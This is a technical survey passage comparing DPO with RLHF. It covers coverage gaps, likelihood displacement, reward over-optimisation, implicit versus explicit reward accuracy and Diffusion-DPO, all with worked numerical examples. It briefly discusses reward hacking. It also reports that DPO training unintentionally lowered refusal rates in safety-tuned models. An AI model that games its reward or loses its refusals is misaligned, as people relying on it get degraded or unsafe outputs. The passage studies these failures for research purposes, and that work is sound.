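A language model has a limited number of weights, so changing the probability of one answer can change that of another. In the earlier example, the answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and $\beta$ is 1. If the network can only raise or lower the probabilities of A and C together, by the same factor, then B's implicit reward can differ from the other two, but A and C always have the same implicit reward.

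Suppose the data now contain nine comparisons of B with C for every comparison of A with B. Most of the B–C comparisons favour B, so DPO lowers C's probability. This also lowers A's probability, from 0.5 to 0.37, although A is the best answer. If the proportions are reversed, A's probability rises to 0.60. A separate reward model that can score each answer freely learns the correct score differences from either dataset. The best policy the restricted network can express under those scores gives A a probability of 0.56 in both cases. DPO's result therefore depends on how often each pair is compared, as Gopalan and colleagues derived in general.

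RLHF first has to learn a reward model, which introduces its own errors. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) derives bounds on how far RLHF and DPO each fall short of the best policy, and RLHF's bound depends on the dimension of the reward. The case for learning a separate reward model is therefore weaker when the reward is high-dimensional.

### Outputs missing from the data

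Real datasets cover very little of what a model could write. Annotators may have compared only two of the possible answers to a prompt. Suppose the network is unrestricted and people have compared only A and B, choosing A 73.1% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the ratio of A's probability to B's is 4.53, whatever probability the model gives C.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
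|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Optimum for the true rewards | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.582 | 0.192 |
| Another minimum of the loss | 0.082 | 0.018 | 0.900 | 0.582 | 1.155 |

The last policy gives C, the worst answer, 90% of the probability without increasing the loss. RLHF can fail here too, because people's choices between A and B provide no information about C. But the reward model must assign C some score, and the KL penalty then limits how much the policy can change C's probability in response. If C scores the same as B, its probability falls from 0.2 to 0.11. It reaches 0.9 only if the reward model mistakenly scores C 3.3 above A.

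Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that any policy RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones RLHF cannot reach. Their counterexample uses an answer that is absent from the preference data and has zero probability under the reference model. RLHF can never produce this answer, but DPO can give it a probability of 0.9. Language models give every answer some probability, so the counterexample does not apply to them directly. The equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved holds no matter how poor the coverage is, but poor coverage leaves many optimal policies, and the two methods can end up at different ones.

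In a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on preferences that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also overrated unseen answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low. PPO generates such answers during training, so the KL penalty applies to them directly.

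Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same weakness when they trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair, in an artificial task with three choices at each step. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that tied preferences make the problem worse, since DPO's optimum can then favour tokens that never appear in a preferred answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats optimisation beyond the coverage of the data as the main risk of both RLHF and DPO.

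### When the winner becomes less probable

DPO trains only the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both answers become less probable. Suppose the preferred answer's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.05 and the rejected answer's drops from 0.3 to 0.003. The ratio between them grows tenfold, which lowers the loss, but other answers now hold about 95% of the probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

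Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, long answers or the interaction of many training examples. Razin and colleagues excluded these causes by training on one prompt with one-token answers. The prompt was a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO, and repeated the experiment with ten different prompts.

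| Model | Winner | Loser | Winner's probability before | Lowest during DPO | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | mainly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

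Other spellings of "Yes" do no harm, but a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" should not start answering "Yes". The cause lies in how a language model scores tokens. It computes an internal vector $h$ and takes the inner product of $h$ with a stored vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. A DPO step on one-token answers moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the winner's vector minus the loser's. This changes the score of any other token in proportion to

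$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l \rangle.$$

"No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with disagreement, so a token with the opposite meaning can gain the most. For longer answers, the effect also depends on how similar the internal vectors are along the two texts. Another theoretical analysis, *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024), finds that the loss lowers the rejected answer's probability faster than it raises the preferred answer's, which also makes displacement more likely.

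The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". After training, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

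Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers had the least similar internal vectors prevented this. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

Displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue that some displacement is expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the winning answers, so it already gives them a high probability, and when DPO moves the model away from the reference, that probability tends to fall. In their experiments, win rates rose at first as the winning answers became less probable, and later declined.

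### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, sets in when training pushes the reward model's score too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled the training data for a second reward model, and the researchers tracked the gold score as they optimised against the second model. DPO's results can deteriorate in the same way, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

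Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset at four points during a single pass through the data and again at the end. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence from the reference model increased. With a weak penalty on divergence, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after only 25% of the data.

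The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had described the gold score in RLHF with a curve that also suits these win rates:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When fitted to the win rates, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall in win rate but not this specific formula.

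DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for length in its data, so the researchers corrected for summary length. The correction changed the curve but did not remove the decline in win rate. They also could not choose the best checkpoint from the DPO loss or from the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs, because neither tracked the win rate. Developers therefore have to judge generated answers to know when to stop training.

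### Why an extra stage can help

DPO had outperformed PPO in the original experiments, but Xu and colleagues found the opposite after tuning PPO more carefully. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. The differences were larger on a safety dataset, where the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, and on competitive programming, where they trained Code Llama 34B. In the table, iterative DPO means the policy repeatedly generated new answers for new preference pairs.

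| Measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness, relative to an existing model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Programming problems solved (CodeContest) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

DPO made the model safe but no more helpful, and on programming it produced meaningless code. The programming result is weak evidence about reward models, though, because PPO's reward came from running the code on test cases. It mainly shows the value of learning from the policy's own attempts.

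Swamy and colleagues tried to distinguish the possible causes, starting with the question of why a separate reward model would help at all. A reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, so it can't contain more information about people's choices than the pairs do, and sampling new answers adds no human judgements. If both methods maximise the same likelihood, the extra step should not improve the result.

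One experiment compared offline and online DPO by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss, the same settings and the same number of training steps for both. Offline DPO learned from human preference pairs. For online DPO, the researchers trained an explicit reward model on those pairs, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries per post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the human data.

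Several explanations for the gap did not fit the results. Both versions used the same regulariser, so better regularisation could not account for it. Nearly tripling the training set with new posts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped further if extra samples simply made the optimisation easier. The reward model also did not need more varied data than DPO, since a round of online training still improved the DPO policy when all the original pairs came from a single SFT model.

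Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple rule for judging from relatively few preference pairs, and reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple rule. DPO searches all policies, including many that correspond to no simple rule. A reward model and a policy are mathematically equivalent representations, but deriving the policy from the reward is much harder than the reverse. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy must choose each token according to everything that might follow it, so its token scores are equivalent to a Q-function, an estimate of future reward. Computing those scores from a reward is the reinforcement learning problem itself, so DPO has the harder task of learning them directly from the preference pairs.

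Their explanation implies that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways.

- **Two-word summaries:** a policy that writes only two words needs hardly any planning. Online training improved the win rate by about 1% at most.
- **Copying a hidden text:** ROUGE-L scores a summary by how closely its words match a human-written one. A perfect judge would need to know that text, and could then simply write it out. Online training brought no improvement.

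Better coverage could also have shrunk the gap in the two-word test, since there are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so preference pairs cover them better. Coverage is a weaker explanation for the ROUGE-L result, because that test did not rely on very short summaries. The proposal also fits the finding that reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at selecting summaries as full-sized ones. All of this evidence comes from summarisation with one family of models. If the proposal is right, the gap should widen on tasks that need long planning and vanish with unlimited preference data, but Swamy and colleagues did not test these predictions.

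### The case for DPO

The later results don't contradict Rafailov and colleagues' claim that DPO is more stable and needs less compute. In Xu and colleagues' tests on introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64 lowered the share solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. They reached 44.4% only after normalising the reward signal, enlarging the batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. With the smaller Code Llama 7B, even the tuned version did slightly worse than SFT, at 29.4% against 30.0%.

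Poor tuning can also distort comparisons against DPO. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning offline DPO, and it scored significantly higher than it had in earlier studies, but online training still beat it.

Much of DPO's remaining disadvantage comes from the fixed dataset, which developers can change while keeping the DPO loss. On the safety dataset, Xu and colleagues first applied DPO to a model that had not seen similar data, and 55.4% of the trained model's answers were safe. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Training on pairs made from the model's own new answers raised it to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. On Anthropic's dialogue data, training on new pairs raised DPO's average score on an independent reward model from 0.611 to 0.678, compared with 0.718 for PPO.

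However, newly sampled pairs must be labeled, and in both the safety and the dialogue experiments, as in those of Swamy and colleagues, an explicit reward model supplied the labels. Used this way, online DPO avoids PPO and its value network, but it brings back the reward model and the repeated sampling that the original method had removed. By 2025, the developers of the most capable models had mostly accepted both. Swamy and colleagues report that such models are almost always trained with a reward model followed by online reinforcement learning, and that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learn from their own samples.

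## How well does a language model's implicit reward rank new answers?

In the online DPO experiments, an explicit reward model labelled the policy's new answers. A DPO-trained policy's implicit reward could do this without a separate network, but it usually ranks new answers less accurately. The two kinds of reward are sometimes equally accurate on answers like those in the training data, but on unfamiliar answers the implicit reward tends to be a few percentage points less accurate, and in some tests it fails completely.

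### What accuracy measures

Implicit reward accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the winner has a higher implicit reward than the loser. For a set $S$ of pairs that the policy did not train on,

$$\text{acc}_S = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(c,\, y_w,\, y_l) \in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[\hat r_\theta(c, y_w) > \hat r_\theta(c, y_l)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}\big[\hat r_\theta(c, y_w) = \hat r_\theta(c, y_l)\big] \Big)$$

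The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half, so random guessing gives 50%. Changing $\beta$ after training doesn't affect accuracy, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Researchers use the same measure for image models, but they first have to estimate the reward.

Calculating the implicit reward requires both the policy and the reference model, and developers don't always release both. When the reference model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability of every answer to 1. The score is then the policy's raw log-probability, which favours short and conventional text.

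A policy's implicit reward can rank a pair of answers correctly even when the policy is more likely to write the worse one. Suppose the reference model gives the winner a probability of 0.001 and the loser 0.010, and training changes these to 0.004 and 0.008. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly because the winner's probability has risen and the loser's has fallen, but the policy still writes the loser twice as often. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), DPO rarely reverses which of two answers is more probable, and reference models often give the worse answer the higher probability. Many leading models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the ranking accuracy they would have reached by optimising the objective perfectly.

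Accuracy is also measured only on existing answers, whereas a policy's quality depends on everything it might write. This helps explain why Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues could not use held-out accuracy to pick the best checkpoint. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two rewards either. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats accuracy, calibration (whether predicted preference rates match the observed ones) and downstream behaviour as separate checks on a reward model. Accuracy matters most when the reward is used to judge answers, for example to label new pairs.

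### The first systematic comparison

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit rewards on familiar and unfamiliar data. They trained a DPO policy and an explicit reward model for each combination of three instruction-tuned models and three preference datasets: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data; Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' replies; and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judges the replies. They then tested both on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three training datasets.

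| Starting model | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

On the same dataset, the explicit reward won 52% of the comparisons, which is close to chance, but it won more than 90% on the other datasets. Both rewards lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, so using an explicit reward model does not eliminate the problem.

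Moving to another dataset changes both the prompts and the answers, so Lin and colleagues ran two more experiments that each changed only one. They changed the prompts by training Gemma-2B on summaries of Reddit posts and testing it on summaries of news articles. They changed the answers by keeping the UltraFeedback prompts but having Llama-3-8B models write new responses, which GPT-4 judged. The implicit reward was less accurate in both cases. Across all five settings (the three training datasets and these two experiments), its accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

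A gap of 3% is not much larger than the effect of tuning. When Lin and colleagues tried twelve combinations of settings for DPO with Gemma-7B, accuracy on UltraFeedback's validation pairs ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%. They chose the settings for both methods on that dataset and reused them elsewhere, so better tuning for each dataset might change some of the results. The consistency of the explicit reward's advantage is more convincing than its size.

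Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena was an exception. Its implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the explicit reward on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, the implicit reward averaged 60.1% and the explicit reward 56.3%. With the other two training datasets, the explicit reward led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

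The difference in accuracy also affected the policies trained on each reward's labels. After two rounds of iterative DPO with Gemma-2B, the policy won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 when the explicit reward labelled the new pairs, and 11.1% when the implicit reward labelled them.

### Judging without being able to write

The gap is surprising because the two rewards can be almost identical in construction. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for its cause. Yong Lin worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. In the later one, both rewards start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in the last step. For an explicit reward, the network reads the whole answer, produces an internal vector $h_{c,y}$, and takes its inner product with a learned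 vector $u$:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(c, y) = \langle u,\, h_{c,y} \rangle$$

The implicit reward instead uses the network's ordinary output layer, which turns internal vectors into token probabilities, and adds up the log-ratios.

One proposed explanation, like Swamy and colleagues' account of DPO, starts from the idea that judging answers is easier than writing them. An explicit reward model only has to judge answers, but an implicit reward is computed from the policy's probabilities, so the policy might have to learn to write good answers to recognise them.

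Razin and colleagues prove that this explanation is wrong. Their Theorem 1 considers a task in which every answer is either correct or incorrect, and calls a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. An implicit reward can meet this standard even if the policy's total probability of giving a correct answer satisfies

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid c) \;\le\; e^{\delta/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid c).$$

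We can show this by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Rescaling shifts all the log-ratios equally, so every correct answer scores exactly $\delta$ above every incorrect one. The total before rescaling was at least one, so rescaling cannot raise any probability, which gives the bound.

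With $\delta$ and $\beta$ both equal to 0.1, the factor is about 2.7. If the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts, the new policy does so less than three times in a million, yet for every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, its implicit reward ranks the correct one higher. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training finds one.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no efficient general method is known for finding one. Each prompt described a random graph with ten points and was paired with a valid route as the winner and an invalid route as the loser. The researchers trained both reward models from Pythia-1B on 1,000 examples. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward scored the valid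 route higher 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward did so 98.0% of the time. The policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes, even for the graphs it had trained on.

The researchers sampled only one route per graph, so the policy might occasionally succeed with more attempts, but it clearly had not learned to write the routes it could judge. The result does not refute Swamy and colleagues, who used the difference between judging and writing to explain why DPO produces worse policies. Razin and colleagues accept that this difference may matter there, and reject it only as an explanation for poor ranking.

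### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

Their own explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on the exact words of an answer. They derive it by asking how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other answer $y'$ to a prompt $c'$. To keep the mathematics manageable, they freeze the network's internal vectors and train only the last layer. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the explicit reward changes by

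$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(c', y') = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{c',y'},\; h_{c,y_w} - h_{c,y_l} \big\rangle$$

Here $g$ is the weight from the DPO gradient, which is the probability that the current reward assigns to the wrong choice. The new answer gains reward if its internal vector is more similar to the winner's than to the loser's. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so a paraphrase of the winner usually gains reward too, even if the two share no words.

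For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training pair:

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(c', y') \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big( \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_w) \big\langle h_{c',y'_{<k}},\, h_{c,y_{w,<l}} \big\rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_l) \big\langle h_{c',y'_{<k}},\, h_{c,y_{l,<l}} \big\rangle \Big)$$

The subscript $<k$ means the text before token $k$. The inner products still measure similarity, but each now has a coefficient, which for an answer $v$ from the training pair is

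$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[y'_k = v_l] - \pi(y'_k \mid c, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid c', y'_{<k}) + \big\langle \pi(\cdot \mid c', y'_{<k}),\; \pi(\cdot \mid c, v_{<l}) \big\rangle$$

If the two tokens are the same, the coefficient is positive, and similarity to the winner raises the reward, as it should. If they differ, the first term is zero and the coefficient can be negative. This is most likely when either token would have fitted in the other's place, as with synonyms, because the two subtracted probabilities are then large. A close paraphrase of the winner can therefore lose reward because of its similarity to the winner.

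In a one-token example, a model answers a yes-or-no question, and a training step uses a pair in which "yes" beat "no". All the answers follow the same text, so their internal vectors are identical and the net effect is just the winner's coefficient minus the loser's.

| Token | Probability before the step | Coefficient with the winner, "yes" | Coefficient with the loser, "no" | Net effect on reward |
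|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | 0.365 | −0.285 | +0.65 |
| sure | 0.30 | −0.435 | −0.085 | −0.35 |
| no | 0.15 | −0.285 | 1.065 | −1.35 |
| never | 0.05 | −0.185 | 0.165 | −0.35 |

"Sure" means much the same as "yes" here, but its reward falls by exactly as much as the reward for "never". The model has learned to prefer "yes" to "no" without learning anything about "sure" and "never".

Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues generalises this case. It assumes that the internal vectors stay frozen, that all training answers are one token long, and that both rewards can fit the training pairs perfectly. On any test pair made of tokens that never appeared as training answers, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50%, however long training lasts. Training never changes the stored vectors of those tokens, so the difference between their rewards stays at zero. After enough training, the explicit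 reward correctly ranks at least every pair that is ranked correctly by the direction that best separates winners from losers in the training data.

In longer answers, the tokens follow different text, so the effects cancel less completely. A paraphrase of the preferred answer can then get a lower implicit reward than a paraphrase of the rejected one.

This happened in a small experiment in which researchers trained every weight, including those that produce the internal vectors. The prompts were statements to agree or disagree with, and four hand-written ways of agreeing were always preferred to four ways of disagreeing. A preferred answer might end in "yes" or "sure", and a rejected one in "no" or "never". The test replaced these with new phrasings that ended in words such as "certainly" and "nope".

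| Answers | Prompts | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| New wording | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| New wording | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward ranked the new phrasings almost perfectly backwards. This happened with all four models tested, at several learning rates and values of $\beta$. The setting is extreme, though, because the training answers were only eight fixed phrases. Real preference data contain far more varied wording, which gives the implicit reward more tokens to learn from.

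### Paraphrase, translation and changes of subject

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds for each. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. The researchers also tested both rewards on mathematics and programming, which they call a domain shift. Each row below covers 18 comparisons, and accuracies within one point of each other count as ties.

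| Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins / ties / implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original answers | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 / 3 / 2 |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 / 2 / 0 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 / 0 / 14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 / 4 / 7 |
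| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 / 5 / 13 |

The explicit reward ranked paraphrases and translations better than the implicit reward did, as the theory predicts. But it already led by 10.6 points on the original answers. Paraphrasing widened that lead only to 10.8 points, and translation narrowed it. Razin and colleagues reply that even ordinary test answers resemble the training answers in content but differ in wording. That is plausible, but it means this experiment mostly shows a general weakness of the implicit reward and shows less about paraphrases in particular.

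The results of a second version of the experiment fit the theory better. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, both rewards reached 97% accuracy on new pairs from the same set. On RewardBench's math pairs, whose solutions are written differently, the explicit reward reached 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. Since both did equally well on the original data, only the change of data can account for the difference.

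Removing the reference model, which only the implicit reward uses, didn't close the gap. The researchers also tested whether the internal vectors partway through an answer could be misleading because they reflect an incomplete text, but giving the explicit reward the average of all the vectors in the answer didn't close the gap either. They ran these checks only with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tried a third kind of reward, in which the language model is asked whether an answer is correct and the score is the probability that it replies "Yes". This reward behaved much like the explicit reward, with 71.4% on the original UltraFeedback answers and 66.6% on the reworded and translated ones, so a linear layer isn't essential for good ranking.

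The explicit reward also separated winning and losing answers more widely, relative to the overall spread of its scores. A wider separation gives reinforcement learning a stronger signal, so an explicit reward could be the better training target even where the implicit reward is equally accurate.

No one has yet explained the implicit reward's success on mathematics and code, and Lin and colleagues' results cast some doubt on it. They trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which also cover mathematics and code. The implicit reward scored 71.7%, close to what Razin and colleagues found, but the explicit reward scored 83.0%. The studies therefore differ mainly in the explicit reward's results. The explicit reward may need more data than the 2,000 pairs Razin and colleagues used, whereas Lin and colleagues used about 100,000. The amount of data might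 also explain why Lin and colleagues found no consistent gap on familiar answers, while Razin and colleagues found a large one. Neither study varied the size of the training set, so this is a guess.

### A check from 2026

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of 1,097 tasks, provides the closest thing to an independent check since then. Each task has four answers that differ in style, such as how formal or technical they are. Language models wrote a separate prompt for each answer, meant to make that answer the only suitable one of the four. For instance, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers.

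The 24 rewards tested included an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the Tulu 3 project, both built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The explicit reward ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the DPO policy's implicit reward ranked 55.4% correctly. The explicit reward picked the best of four answers 39.3% of the time and the implicit reward 31.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Zephyr-7B-Beta, the other DPO policy tested, did slightly worse than the one from Tulu 3.

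The gap of about 7 points matches the largest that Lin and colleagues found. However, Zhou and Li compared models that others had released instead of training the two rewards side by side, so differences in training could account for part of the gap. Their results support the finding that implicit rewards rank unfamiliar answers less accurately. But because their benchmark rewords only the prompts, it does not test whether sensitivity to an answer's exact words is the reason.

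## How is the implicit reward estimated in a diffusion model?

A diffusion model gives no exact probability for an image, so researchers estimate the implicit reward from the network's error in predicting noise. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds noise to an image and has both the policy and the reference model predict that noise. The image gets a positive reward if the policy's prediction is closer to the actual noise than the reference model's. This rule follows from the DPO loss after several steps, some exact and some approximate.

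### Moving the reward to whole trajectories

DPO needs the ratio $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)/p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)$, and *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the integral over trajectories as the obstacle to computing it. Rewriting the sampler as a deterministic differential equation makes it possible to compute an image's density numerically. But this takes many passes through the network for each image, and training would have to backpropagate through all of them.

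The probability of a single trajectory is easy to compute, so Diffusion-DPO gives the reward to trajectories instead. Write $R(c, x_{0:T})$ for the reward of a trajectory, and let the reward of an image be the average of $R$ over the trajectories that could have produced it. The KL penalty also moves to trajectories:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x_{0:T} \sim p_\theta}\big[R(c, x_{0:T})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)\big]$$

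The new penalty is at least as large as the old one, because two models can produce the same images by different trajectories. This doesn't change the optimum for an unrestricted policy. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model reaches image A by two trajectories, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and image B by one trajectory, with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The optimal policy gives the three trajectories probabilities of 0.439, 0.292 and 0.269, so A has a total probability of 0.731. Optimizing over the two images alone gives A the same probability. The optimal policy changes how often A appears but keeps the two trajectories to A in the same proportion. A real diffusion model can only approximate this optimum, because it always starts from the same distribution of pure noise and moves in Gaussian steps.

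From here the algebra is the same as for text, with a trajectory in place of an answer. The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(R/\beta)$, and solving for the reward gives

$$R(c, x_{0:T}) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c).$$

The winner and loser share a prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels again. Putting the policy in place of $p^*$ gives the loss

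$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,\, x_0^w,\, x_0^l)} \log \sigma\left( \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T}^w,\; x_{1:T}^l}\left[ \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}^w \mid c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}^l \mid c)} \right] \right).$$

The inner average is taken over the trajectories by which the policy could have arrived at each of the two images. It replaces the integral but is still hard to compute. The sampler runs from noise to image, and nobody knows how to run it so that it ends in one particular image from a dataset. *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this posterior over trajectories as intractable. The posterior also changes with every update of the policy, and each trajectory has up to a thousand steps, which both models would have to evaluate for both images.

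### From a trajectory to one timestep

Both models start from the same pure noise, so the log-ratio of a trajectory is a sum over its denoising steps:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

A sum of $T$ terms is $T$ times their average, and one term chosen at random estimates that average. However, the sum is inside the logistic loss, and replacing it with a random estimate does not give an unbiased estimate of the loss.

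The function $-\log \sigma$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Moving the average over timesteps and noisy images outside this function therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, and training lowers that bound instead of the loss itself.

The bound can be loose. Suppose there are only two timesteps and, after scaling by $\beta T$, the winner leads by 3 at one and trails by 1 at the other. The average lead is 1, so the original loss is 0.313. The bound instead averages the two separate losses, 0.049 and 1.313, which gives 0.681. It equals the original loss only if the lead is the same at every timestep. The bound also changes what the policy learns. The original loss would give both timesteps a weight of 0.27 in the gradient, whereas the bound gives 0.05 to the timestep with the correct ranking and 0.73 to the other. Training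 therefore pushes the policy to rank the pair correctly at every noise level, not only in total.

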